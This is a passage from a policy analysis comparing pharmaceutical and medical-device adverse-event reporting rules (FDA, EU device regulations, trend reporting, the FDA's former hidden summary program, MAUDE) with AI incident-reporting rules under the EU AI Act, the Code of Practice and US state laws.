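Companies include serious expected events, meaning those already on the label, in periodic reports, which they file quarterly for the first three years after a drug's approval and annually after that. Each periodic report must include a separate case report for every such event. An annual report is due within 60 days of the anniversary of approval, so a labeled harm that occurs just after one anniversary may not reach the FDA for about 14 months, whereas an unlabeled one must be reported within 15 days.

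In some cases, listing a harm on the label does remove the duty to report it. Periodic reports don't have to cover events that occurred abroad, or that the company learned of from scientific literature or post-approval studies, unless the 15-day rule applied to them. So if a serious harm occurs abroad and the label already lists it, the company doesn't have to report it to the FDA under this regulation.

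In other respects the regulation is broader than most documentation-based tests. It covers overdoses and drug abuse, and it counts a drug's failure to have its expected effect as an adverse event. A company can't exclude misuse from its reports by warning patients against it. If the company fails to keep the required records and file the required reports, the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval.

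### European devices

European law goes further than American law in letting documentation replace individual reports, but it asks more of the documentation. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), device makers must report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days. Article 87 exempts expected side-effects on three conditions:

- the maker has clearly documented them in the product information
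- it has quantified them in the technical documentation, a file that it keeps for regulators and reviewers
- they are subject to trend reporting, which means that the maker must report a significant rise in their frequency or severity

As written, the exemption covers even a fatal side-effect, which an American device maker would have to report individually.

The exemption covers only side-effects. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together regulators from the member states, publishes guidance that is influential but not legally binding. Its *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023) defines a side-effect as an unwanted medical effect on the body from normal use of the device. Effects that result from a malfunction, a deterioration in performance or inadequate information don't count. An allergic reaction to the nickel in an implant could be an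 expected side-effect. A battery that runs down faster than the instructions indicate is a malfunction, and a warning from the maker doesn't make it a side-effect.

To be exempt from reporting, an expected harm must also be acceptable when weighed against the device's benefits. A maker therefore can't avoid reporting a dangerous product's harms just by describing them accurately.

MDCG has since revised this guidance twice. The first revision extended it to diagnostic tests, according to Casus Consulting (2024). The second made minor clarifications on January 7, 2025 (Van Garsse, *Second revision to MDCG 2023-3 Guidance document released*, 2025). That version was still current in August 2026, when OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2023-3* (2026) explained it to manufacturers.

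#### When the warning itself is the incident

The regulation's definition of an incident, in Article 2(64), includes "any inadequacy in the information supplied by the manufacturer". MDCG's examples include instructions that lead to a mistake because they don't explain how to calibrate a device, and wording that the intended user can't readily understand. If inadequate information caused serious harm, or might have, the manufacturer has to report a serious incident.

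Under this definition, a vague disclosure can create a reporting duty instead of removing one. Suppose the developer knew that the coding assistant deleted files but warned only of "unintended actions", and a customer therefore gave the assistant access to the only copy of some records, which it deleted. The customer could argue that the warning was inadequate, whatever caused the deletion. Someone would still have to judge what an adequate warning would have included, but the developer could no longer end the dispute by citing a catch-all warning.

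MDCG also counts training, promotional and sales material, and statements by the manufacturer, as information supplied. At DEF CON, the judges had no rule for choosing between OLMo's card and Ai2's other documents. Under the European approach, a maker that disclaims a use in its manual but promotes it in a sales brochure can't expect regulators to look only at the manual.

MDCG doesn't count a user's mistake as an incident if the user simply forgot a step, but it does if the device's design contributed, for instance through a confusing display or alarm. A lawyer who knows that a chatbot invents cases but forgets to check them resembles the forgetful user. If the chatbot marks both real and invented cases as "verified", its design contributed to the error.

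MDCG also excludes "abnormal use", which is deliberate use for a purpose outside the instructions, from incident reporting. But the maker still has to document these cases in its quality system. If they show that doctors regularly use the device in another way, the maker can check whether its stated purpose is still appropriate. Cattell and colleagues proposed a similar common-use clause, but theirs includes a threshold at which the maker has to accept the new use.

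#### Who has to prove that an event was expected

A manufacturer must report a potentially serious incident unless it can show before the deadline that the incident is an expected side-effect. It must also report any event that it is unsure is reportable.

Doctors, patients and other users can also report directly to the authorities, which then inform the maker. If the maker believes the event was an expected side-effect, it has to explain why. An authority that disagrees can demand a full report and follow-up action. This gives outsiders a way to challenge how the maker interprets its own documents, much like the independent panel in Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. But it works only if someone other than the maker reports the event, and a patient who has read about a side-effect in the leaflet may see no reason to report it.

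The maker's documents can also affect when it must report harms that aren't exempt. It must always report a death within 10 days. It must report any other serious deterioration in health within 10 days if the deterioration was unanticipated, or 15 if it had considered the cause in its risk analysis. An authority may also agree to accept periodic summaries of serious incidents that are common and well documented.

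### European diagnostic tests

A court case invented by a model is much closer to a wrong result from a diagnostic test than to a side-effect or a malfunction. It can't be a side-effect because it isn't a medical effect on anyone's body, and calling it a malfunction is awkward when the model is working as its developer expected.

Suppose a test for an infection gives a false positive for one in every 200 healthy people. The test need not be broken for this to happen. Its maker expected these errors and measured how often they occur. A regulator can learn very little from a single false positive, just as from one message that slips past a spam filter, but a rise in the rate could mean that something has changed.

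The EU regulates these tests under a separate law, Regulation (EU) 2017/746, which exempts "expected erroneous results" from individual reporting. In guidance reproduced by Casus Consulting, MDCG defines an erroneous result as one that is inadequate, inaccurate or imprecise. Such a result is expected only if it falls within the performance the maker has stated. Depending on the test, the maker may have to state the test's diagnostic sensitivity, which is the share of people with a condition that it correctly identifies, and the smallest amount of a substance it can detect.

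According to MDCG, the maker of a test must document and quantify the test's errors in both the product information and the technical documentation. For other devices, the figure for side-effects need only appear in the technical documentation, which users don't normally see. MDCG's later draft on how to report rising error rates, *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), words the requirement for tests more loosely and places the figure only in the technical documentation. The stricter version would be much more useful for AI, because customers and outside testers could see the figure.

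A wrong result counts as an incident if the maker hasn't documented and quantified that kind of error. The maker must report it individually if it led to serious harm or might have. As with side effects, the maker has to report a result if it can't prove in time that the result was expected.

MDCG also counts indirect harm. Tests seldom hurt anyone directly, but patients suffer when a doctor believes a wrong result and chooses the wrong treatment, or none. The test maker must still report the harm even though the doctor made the decision, just as the event is still an incident under the OECD definition even though the lawyer decided to file the brief.

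### A worked example of trend reporting

Suppose a maker documents a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, and customers run 20,000 tests on healthy people in a year. The expected number of false positives is

0.005 × 20,000 = 100

The actual number will vary by chance. If the errors are independent, a Poisson distribution describes the variation well, and its standard deviation is the square root of the expected number, which here is 10. The distance between an observed count and the expected one, in standard deviations, is

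*z* = (observed − expected) / √expected

If customers report 110 false positives, *z* is 1. Chance alone would produce at least that many in about 17 percent of years, so the maker has little reason to suspect a problem. If they report 130, *z* is 3. Chance alone would produce at least that many in only about 0.2 percent of years, so the error rate has very probably risen above 0.5 percent.

Under trend reporting, the maker files one report about the increase in false positives and investigates its cause. This avoids the problem raised by the coding assistant's 90 deletions, because nobody has to decide which 30 of the 130 false positives were unexpected. An earlier MDCG draft, *Questions and Answers on Trend reporting* (2024), gives the example of a test that is less sensitive in use than the maker claimed, for which the maker should file a trend report.

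If the maker documented no rate, there is no expected number to compare with 130, and the maker loses the exemption. The table assumes that every false positive might have led to serious harm, and that the maker's threshold for a trend report is three standard deviations.

| What the maker documented | 110 false positives | 130 false positives |
|---|---|---|
| False positives at a rate of 0.5% | No trend report | One trend report |
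| False positives at a rate of 1% | No trend report | No trend report |
| False positives, but no rate | 110 individual reports | 130 individual reports |

Makers have a strong reason to publish a false positive rate (last row) and a reason to publish a high one (middle row). At a documented rate of 1 percent, the maker expects 200 false positives, with a standard deviation of about 14. The reporting threshold is 243, so the true rate could more than double, from 0.5 to 1.2 percent, before the maker had to report anything.

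Two things discourage a maker from inflating its published error rate. Buyers can compare the rate with a competitor's, and the maker has to show that the errors are acceptable given the test's benefits. Neither is likely to prevent a small exaggeration.

#### Choices that the maker still controls

The maker also chooses the statistical method, the threshold and the length of the observation period, and records them in its surveillance plan. These choices can matter as much as the documented rate.

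The calculation above assumes that errors are independent, but a bad batch of chemicals can produce many at once. If false positives always came in groups of four, the expected 100 would consist of 25 groups. The standard deviation would then be 20 instead of 10, and 130 false positives would be only 1.5 standard deviations above the expected number. A maker that believes its errors cluster this way can reasonably set a higher threshold, but a maker could also claim clustering only because it wants a higher threshold.

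A low threshold also causes false alarms. At two standard deviations, a product with a steady rate and 100 expected events per period would trigger a false alarm in about 3 percent of periods. A company that tracked 70 such types of event, about as many as the average drug label lists, would get about two false alarms per period.

The number of uses also affects the result. In 2 million uses, a 0.5 percent error rate means an expected 10,000 errors with a standard deviation of 100, so an increase of just 3 percent would reach the three-standard-deviation threshold. In 400 uses, the expected number is two, and reaching the threshold would take seven errors, or three and a half times the documented rate. This helps explain why EU law requires an increase for ordinary devices to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter to the balance of benefits and risks. For expected errors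 in diagnostic tests, a significant increase over the stated performance is enough.

The test maker also has to count errors in use as thoroughly as it did when measuring the expected rate. If it measured a false positive rate of 0.5 percent in a careful trial but learns of later errors only through complaints, it may hear about only one in five. If 500 false positives occurred, it would then count 100, the number it expected. An AI developer with access to its users' logs might count failures more completely than a test maker can, but only failures its monitoring detects.

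Regulators want to see some of these choices. The European Commission's *Manufacturer Trend Report Document*, a draft guide to what makers should submit, asks for the number of events and the number of devices over several periods, starting two periods before the maker detected the trend. The maker also has to say what it counted as the number of devices, such as units sold, tests performed or devices still in operation. This can change a rate considerably, as Anthropic's choice between 141,000 and 481 million transcripts shows.

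The baseline can also change. Under MDCG's 2025 draft, a previously unknown kind of event "becomes expected" once the maker has analyzed it, and the maker should then quantify it and watch for increases. That is reasonable, because regulators learn less from the next identical case than from the first. But if a maker responded to 130 false positives by raising its documented rate from 0.5 to 0.65 percent, 130 would become the expected number. Under the Commission's draft, the maker would have to describe any change to its thresholds and justify a decision to take no corrective action. Authorities can also do their own assessment and order measures.

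#### Proposed changes to the European rules

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed to simplify both regulations. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, reports that an evaluation found unnecessary costs for companies and delays for patients. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would keep the exemptions for expected side-effects and erroneous results, and extend the general deadline for reporting other serious incidents from 15 days to 30.

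The Commission's proposal would also require device makers to file trend reports in more cases. Makers currently have to report an increase only if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and has led or may lead to unacceptable risks. The proposal would remove the second condition, so makers could no longer withhold a report on the grounds that they considered the resulting risk acceptable.

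### How far the comparison with AI holds

Medical companies don't have full control over their product documents. Depending on a device's risk class, a European maker must involve a notified body, an independent organization that assesses products, before selling it. The FDA has the final say over drug labels. AI developers generally publish model cards without anyone else's approval, so no outsider can reject an inflated failure rate before publication.

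Some of the medical rules would work without prior approval. An adjudicator can compare a disclosed limitation with an event and decide whether the event was more severe or more specific. Checking whether the developer gave a rate is even easier. A rule that the developer must prove an event was expected would also work without prior approval, but someone would need the authority to reject the proof. Deciding whether a model's benefits justify its failure rate is much harder. Regulators make that judgment for medical products using clinical evidence that AI developers seldom have.

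The specificity rule also depends on a shared vocabulary. Any real event is more specific than its description, since it happened to a particular person on a particular day. Medicine avoids this problem because doctors broadly agree on which differences amount to a separate diagnosis. There is no similar agreement about AI failures. If a card warns that an assistant "may delete files", the developer and a company that lost its customer database could disagree about whether the warning covers that loss. By analogy with liver necrosis, the company has the better argument that it doesn't, but such rulings would not be predictable until someone developed the categories.

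#### One rate for many uses

A general-purpose model's overall failure rate is difficult to interpret because the model has no single purpose, whereas a medical device has a stated one, and a test for one infection does much the same thing each time.

Suppose a coding assistant makes a certain error in 0.25 percent of short tasks and 1.5 percent of long ones. If 20 percent of its 20,000 tasks in a year are long, it makes 40 errors in short tasks and 60 in long ones, or 100 in all. The developer documents the overall rate of 0.5 percent. The following year, customers trust the assistant more, and 32 percent of its 20,000 tasks are long. It now makes 34 errors in short tasks and 96 in long ones, for a total of 130.

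That would trigger a trend report even though the model hadn't changed. The report would still be useful because customers are experiencing more errors, but an investigation of the model would find no defect. It would be more worrying if customers switched to easier tasks while the model got worse, because the total might stay at 100 and hide the decline.

The developer could avoid both problems by documenting separate rates for short and long tasks. It could do the same for other important uses, but it would soon have hundreds of rates, many based on too few events to be informative. A sensible compromise would be to document rates only for the failures that do the most damage in the most common uses. Failures without a rate would remain individually reportable, as they are for diagnostic tests.

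#### A new version every few weeks

The medical rules also assume that a product stays roughly the same for long enough to have a stable rate of harm. This suits drugs, because the molecule stays the same even though the label may change, but AI products can change within weeks. Google DeepMind, for example, released four models in seven weeks in the fall of 2026.

Developers can sometimes collect enough data even between frequent updates. A widely used chatbot may reach 20,000 conversations within minutes, so its developer could detect a large increase in a common error almost immediately. But the developer of a specialized product might release a new version before seeing enough cases of a rare failure in the old one.

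Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* explains that the European Commission's proposal would let the maker of a device that contains AI agree on a plan for future changes with its notified body, and then make those changes without fresh approval. Such a plan could also set a failure rate that every later version has to meet. Without that fixed baseline, a developer that published a new, higher rate with each release might never have a trend to report.

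## What happened when known device problems left the public record

For more than 20 years, the FDA let some device makers report known problems in spreadsheets that the public could not see. Normally, a maker's report of a malfunction, serious injury or death goes into MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), a public database that doctors, hospitals and researchers search for signs of a dangerous device. Under an exemption called alternative summary reporting, these makers instead sent the FDA periodic lists. An FDA official described the problems covered by the exemption as "well-known and well-documented with the FDA".

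### Too many reports for 15 reviewers

Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, proposed the program to device makers. He explained its origins in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, the 2019 KFF Health News investigation that made the program widely known. After scandals over under-reporting, device companies faced criminal penalties, and an office with about 15 reviewers began receiving thousands of reports a month. Many were so similar that reading them individually was "mind-numbing". With a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, reviewers could quickly check for new problems or a jump in old ones.

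In one early exemption letter, the FDA (1997) reasoned that the events "have been reported for years to the agency". The maker still had to file ordinary reports of fires, explosions and anything it considered unusual. The FDA added more devices over time. The Gray Sheet's *CDRH To Start New Year By Expanding Alternative Summary Reporting* (2001) said officials expected surgical staplers and ventilators to become eligible early that year. According to Kessler, staplers were an easy choice because they malfunctioned so often. Frequent failures of a familiar kind were therefore a reason to take a device's reports out of MAUDE.

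Makers reported about 481,000 events through the program in 2017, and at least 1.1 million from 2016 until the investigation. An FDA spokeswoman said that summaries let the agency review events more efficiently "without sacrificing the quality of our review". To read the 2017 events one by one, 15 people would each have had to read about 130 every working day. The FDA probably had more reviewers by then, but its defense is still plausible.

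At first the FDA published the list of exempted devices, but by 2019 it would not give reporters a complete list of the roughly 100 involved. Robert Califf, the agency's deputy commissioner and then its commissioner between 2015 and 2017, said he had never heard of the program. Neither had the device experts at ECRI, a nonprofit that advises hospitals on device safety.

### What surgeons found in MAUDE

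A surgical stapler cuts tissue and seals the edges. If it fails on a large blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix when the stapler locked up. He searched MAUDE for similar cases and "there was nothing". But when he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

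In 2016, the public MAUDE database received 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000. Anyone who searched only MAUDE would have seen less than 1 percent of that year's stapler reports.

That comparison understates how many reports were public in MAUDE, because makers also filed public reports under "staples". KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* describes a later FDA count that combined staplers and staples. From 2011 through 2018, the agency received nearly 110,000 reports, more than 56,000 of which were not public. A surgeon who searched for both words at the end of 2018 could have found a little under half of the total.

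The public share was probably smaller while the exemption was in force. Medtronic, which owns the stapler maker Covidien, said it had used exemptions through July 2017. Its public reports of staple malfunctions and injuries rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018. A change in where the company sent its reports is a much more likely explanation than staples becoming 11 times as dangerous.

The exemption also distorted comparisons between brands. Ethicon, the other major maker, said it had not used the exemption. A hospital that compared the two companies in MAUDE would have seen Ethicon's malfunctions but only some of Medtronic's, so Ethicon could look worse because it reported publicly. Christine Posin, a consultant who once managed a device firm, said sales representatives could print out just the public reports to win over a doctor.

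Nobody has estimated how many injuries surgeons would have avoided with the full figures. Kwazneski's survey suggests many surgeons already knew staplers could fail, though not how often or which models failed most. Some warning signs were public all along. Makers had to report most deaths in MAUDE, and in 2004 S. Lori Brown, then at the FDA, wrote in a surgical journal that makers had filed more than 5,100 stapler reports in the hidden program's first 28 months.

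The FDA had the full figures throughout, yet it kept these staplers in its lowest-risk class, alongside tongue depressors and bandages. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the agency proposed a change in April 2019, after its own review and reporting by Kaiser Health News (now KFF Health News). The FDA's *Surgical Staplers and Staples* explains that staplers for internal use have been in a higher-risk class since October 2021, and their makers must meet special requirements and notify the agency before selling a new model. The FDA also issued recommendations for the staplers' labeling that month, about 20 years after it had made them eligible for the exemption.

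### How the program ended

The FDA revoked most of the exemptions in 2017. It required makers that were still exempt to file a public "companion" report stating how many events each quarterly summary covered. In 2019, Jeff Shuren announced in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the agency was revoking the last 13 makers' exemptions. He said it had granted 108 exemptions in total since 1997.

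That June, the FDA released 5.7 million of the hidden reports, by KFF Health News's count. Medical Device Network, a trade publication, puts the figure at more than six million. It found 2.4 million reports about blood glucose meters, which are very widely used, and more than half a million about breast implants, most often for ruptures.

The files also contained 176 deaths. About two-thirds involved certain heart valves for which the program allowed death reports, but the other 59 were ineligible. The FDA said it normally contacted a maker that filed an ineligible event, but only eight of the 59 appeared to have been revised in later reports. Makers had to sort known problems from events that needed a full report, and outsiders could not catch their mistakes.

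### Grouping known events and hiding the groups

The program grouped similar events into summaries and kept those summaries from the public. The FDA's efficiency argument justifies only the grouping, since reviewers could have worked just as fast if the summaries had been public.

For surgeons, most of the damage came from hiding the reports rather than from summarizing them. If makers had grouped the 10,000 stapler malfunctions of 2016 into 50 public summaries, each with a description and a count, Kwazneski would have found them and could have added up the counts. He would have learned nothing if the FDA had received 10,000 detailed individual reports and kept them secret.

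Grouping reports can also make events harder for outsiders to understand. The old spreadsheets described each event mainly with codes. FDA's 2017 proposal for a replacement, *Medical Devices and Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program for Manufacturers*, gives the example of a report coded for both corrosion and an electrical fault. Either problem might have caused the other, or the two might be unrelated. FDA staff had a written description of the types of events from the manufacturer's exemption request, but an outsider with only the codes could not tell how the two problems were related.

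A public summary can also mislead people who count reports. Under a separate exemption, makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, could file a single public report for many injuries alleged in lawsuits. One such report came with a spreadsheet of 1,175 patients, but anyone tallying MAUDE entries would have counted one injury. Getting the details from the FDA could take up to two years.

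| Program | Events covered | What the public saw |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative summary reporting before 2017 | Known malfunctions and serious injuries | Nothing |
| Alternative summary reporting, 2017–2019 | The same, for the remaining exemptions | A quarterly report with the number of events |
| Lawsuit summaries | Injuries alleged in court | One report, which could stand for more than 1,000 patients |
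| Voluntary malfunction summary reporting, since 2018 | Malfunctions only | A quarterly report with a description and a count |

### The replacement program

The FDA still lets manufacturers report malfunctions in groups, but it now publishes those reports. The FDA's *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* (2018) lets them file quarterly summaries in MAUDE for eligible device types. Each summary covers one brand, one model and one problem or combination of problems, and must describe what happened in about as much detail as an individual report.

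Makers must still file individual reports for deaths, serious injuries, and the first malfunction of any type they have not previously reported for that device. New kinds of device are generally ineligible for summary reporting for two years, because the FDA wants prompt and detailed reports while it learns how they fail. If a maker discovers that a malfunction in an earlier summary seriously injured someone, it must file an individual report within 30 days and reduce the summary's count by one.

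Several members of the public objected that the program would make malfunctions less visible. The FDA replied that reports would arrive later but contain the same information. Under the program, a report of a malfunction in early January may not arrive until the end of April, instead of within 30 days. Ordinary reports often arrive even later. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes an analysis that found more than 1.2 million reports filed after the legal deadline, over 400,000 of them more than six months after the maker learned of the event.

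The main evaluation is the FDA's own pilot, in which volunteer companies cut the number of reports by more than 87 percent. The agency concluded that the summaries preserved the essential information and were practical for large and small firms. It did not report whether reviewers or hospitals spotted dangerous devices any sooner. At that rate of reduction, 100 malfunctions might appear as 13 reports, so simply counting reports can now greatly understate the number of malfunctions. Each report's description gives the number it covers, but a researcher has to know to look there.

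Outside evidence is indirect. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices that use AI. Makers had recalled 6.7 percent of those eligible for summary reporting, compared with 1.7 percent of the rest. But the study recorded only eligibility, not whether makers filed summaries, and the FDA decides eligibility by device type. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, their estimate was compatible with no difference.

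### Known to the regulator or disclosed by the maker

The old exemption depended on what the FDA knew rather than on what the label said, which distinguishes it from a documentation-based definition of an AI incident. Shuren noted that the labeling "often" already described the exempted events, so what the FDA knew and what the label said overlapped. But a maker could not get an exemption just by adding a warning. It had to apply to the FDA, which set the conditions and still received a list of the events.

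Under a purely documentation-based definition, a developer could exclude a failure by publishing a sentence about it, and might not have to send anyone a count, which makes the risk greater in that respect than the stapler case suggests. However, a disclosed limitation is at least public, whereas a surgeon who searched MAUDE might find no sign of the stapler problem. A reader of the disclosure would know that the failure exists but not whether it was becoming more common.

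### What MAUDE records about AI-enabled devices

MAUDE also covers medical devices that use AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 such devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98 percent of the reports. The two with the most reports were a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these are bad products, because MAUDE does not record how often people use a device, and the makers of these products may be more diligent about reporting.

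An absence of reports is also poor evidence of safety. Ren and colleagues found no MAUDE report or European safety notice for 826 of the 903 devices they studied. Yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of those 826, about half of all the recalled devices in the study.

More recent counts are higher, partly because there are more devices. A Reuters investigation, carried by Tuoi Tre News under the title *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. Only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others may have nothing to do with AI, or the person reporting may not have been able to tell whether AI was involved.

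The TruDi Navigation System shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are. In about three years on the market without AI, it had seven malfunction reports and one injury report. After its maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. The increase deserves investigation, but the number of operations may have grown, and FDA reports cannot establish what caused an injury. TruDi's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the system caused any injuries.

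Missing and misfiled information adds to the problem. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73 percent did not state whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43 percent for devices in general. Both deaths in the sample were unrelated to the device, according to the reports. In another case, a manufacturer filed an injury report after a heart test missed a patient's disease, but later traced the error to a human analyst.

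Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic had already disclosed in its product literature that the AI can misclassify these events. The company reviewed all 16 cases, concluded that the device had missed only one event, and attributed some of the other reports to data display problems. Under a test that excludes documented limitations, Medtronic could have dismissed all 16 as disclosed misclassifications, and the display problems might have gone unexamined.

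### AI failures that no single report can show

MAUDE sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and each report normally starts with something that happened to a patient. Some AI failures appear only when someone compares many patients. If a device estimates that a patient has an 80 percent chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate isn't necessarily wrong, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its predictions are badly wrong, even though none of the 70 healthy patients' cases would prove it alone.

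Babic and colleagues describe other failures that don't fit MAUDE's categories:

- The relationship between patients' characteristics and their illnesses changes, or differs in a new region, so the device's predictions become less accurate.
- Doctors use the device on different kinds of patients from those in its training data, such as older, thinner men instead of younger, obese ones.
- Two patients who are alike in every medically relevant way get different results, for example because a skin cancer detector reacts to the contrast between a mole and pale skin.
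- The device works well on average but makes more errors for one group.

Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it without telling anyone. To find such problems, Babic and colleagues suggest that makers send the FDA quarterly updates on performance, major changes to the training data, and where and for whom doctors use the device. Makers would also have to check whether similar patients get similar results.

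Better labels could help too. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined devices cleared from 1995 to July 2023 and found that only 6.1 percent of the summaries supporting clearance reported safety risks. Makers can state on the label whom they tested the device on, although users can't learn from a label that the device's accuracy has declined since it was written. If a hospital in California learns that a maker tested its device only on white men aged 35 to 49 in New York, it has a reason to check the device's results before relying on them for young Black women.

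## How AI incident laws use the developer's documents

None of the main AI incident laws excuses a developer from reporting a failure just because it disclosed the failure beforehand. The European Union's AI Act defines incidents by a list of serious harms, and California, New York and Illinois each list the same four events. The developer's documents can still affect what counts as an incident, mainly through its descriptions of the system's performance and purpose. The state laws also penalize large developers for breaking their published promises, even if nobody was hurt.

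| Law | What the developer must report | How its documents could matter |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An incident or malfunction that leads to a listed harm | They help determine what is a malfunction and which uses count |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | They have no stated role |
| California, New York and Illinois | Four named events | They might set the baseline for "materially increased" risk |

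### High-risk systems in the AI Act

The AI Act places many of its duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" that results, directly or indirectly, in one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
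- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider, usually the developer, must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of infrastructure. Near misses don't count, because the event has to lead to harm.

The Act doesn't explain what "incident" or "malfunctioning" means. In September 2025 the Commission offered an interpretation in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*. Under this draft, a system malfunctions if any of its functions doesn't perform as intended, or if it falls short of the performance that the provider stated in its technical documentation for regulators.

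The Commission doesn't appear to have published a final version of the guidance. It took comments on the draft until November 7, 2025, according to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which gives the Commission more time than it planned for. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

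### What a provider gains by understating performance

Suppose a system ranks emergency calls by urgency, and in the provider's tests it recognizes 95 percent of cardiac arrests. If a city receives 1,000 cardiac arrest calls a year, the system should miss about 50. Then a faulty update lowers the recognition rate to 88 percent, and the system misses 120.

If the provider had documented the true figure of 95 percent, the system would now count as malfunctioning. But if the provider had cautiously documented 85 percent, the system could miss 150 calls a year and still meet its stated performance. Someone could still argue that the system isn't performing as intended, but they would need evidence of what the provider intended, such as its original test results.

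The provider gains little from this, because a serious incident can result from an "incident" as well as from a malfunction. The Commission's examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy, and it doesn't tie either to a documented figure. If the system ranks a cardiac arrest as a minor complaint and the caller dies because the ambulance comes too late, the provider has to report the death whether it documented 95 percent accuracy or 85 percent.

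Another sentence in the draft gives providers a weak argument for not counting errors within the documented rate as incidents. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in "the characteristics of performance", and a provider could argue that such errors aren't deviations. That reading would bring the AI Act much closer to a documentation-based definition. But the Commission warns against a strict distinction between incidents and malfunctions, and several of its examples of indirect harm begin with one wrong result, such as a system wrongly classifying a patient as low risk. The final guidance could settle this in one sentence by stating that an error at the documented rate is an incident if it causes serious harm.

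AI systems that are themselves medical devices are an exception, because under the AI Act their providers report only breaches of fundamental rights. Harm to patients falls under EU device law, which can exempt documented and quantified side-effects, and wrong results from diagnostic tests, from individual reporting. A published error rate may therefore help exempt the provider of an AI system that reads blood samples from reporting some errors individually, which it can't do for the provider of the system for emergency calls.

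### Uses that the provider warned against

The provider also defines the system's intended purpose. The Commission would limit reporting to harm from uses that fit this purpose or from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and would exclude unexpected misuse and unexpected user errors. The OECD definition is broader and covers every kind of misuse.

A provider could try to limit what counts as an incident by defining its system's intended purpose narrowly. It might state that the system is only for calls in German and warn dispatchers not to use it for other languages. If a dispatcher uses it for a call in Turkish and the caller dies, the warning puts the call outside the intended purpose. But the warning is also good evidence that the provider foresaw the misuse, and foreseeable misuse counts. American device law gives such a warning more weight, but only when the resulting malfunction did no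 serious harm.

The provider's best reply would be that the death resulted from an unexpected user error, because nobody expects trained dispatchers to ignore a clear instruction. That may be persuasive the first time, but after the tenth such call the provider could hardly describe the error as unexpected.

Most failures on a typical list of limitations will go unreported because the harm isn't grave enough. The Commission would count harm to property as serious only if the property can no longer serve its purpose and the damage exceeds 5 percent of the purchase price. It would count breaches of fundamental rights only if they are significant and large-scale, as when a recruitment system excludes people because of their ethnicity. The lawyer's brief with invented precedents would probably not meet these thresholds even if the chatbot were a high-risk system.

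Authorities also hear from deployers, the organizations that use high-risk systems. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell both the provider and the authorities, and the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. A hospital or city that disagrees with the provider about whether an error was expected can therefore give the authorities its own account.

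### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Chatbots and coding assistants usually run on general-purpose models, which have separate rules. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act applies to those with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

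Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, and a model is just one part of a system. The Commission covers models through separate guidelines and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), whose Commitment 9 covers incident reporting. The Code is voluntary, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and providers may show compliance with the Act in other ways.

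According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, signatories have agreed to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents involving their models, and to give users and other developers a way to report them. A signatory's first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity. The signatory then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

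The reports cover the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective action and the root cause. A sentence in a system card doesn't provide any of this information about the event. If a coding assistant wiped out a hospital's records, the developer could mention that it had disclosed accidental deletions, but it would still have to explain why this one happened and what it had changed. The disclosure might even lead to harder questions about why the developer hadn't fixed the problem.

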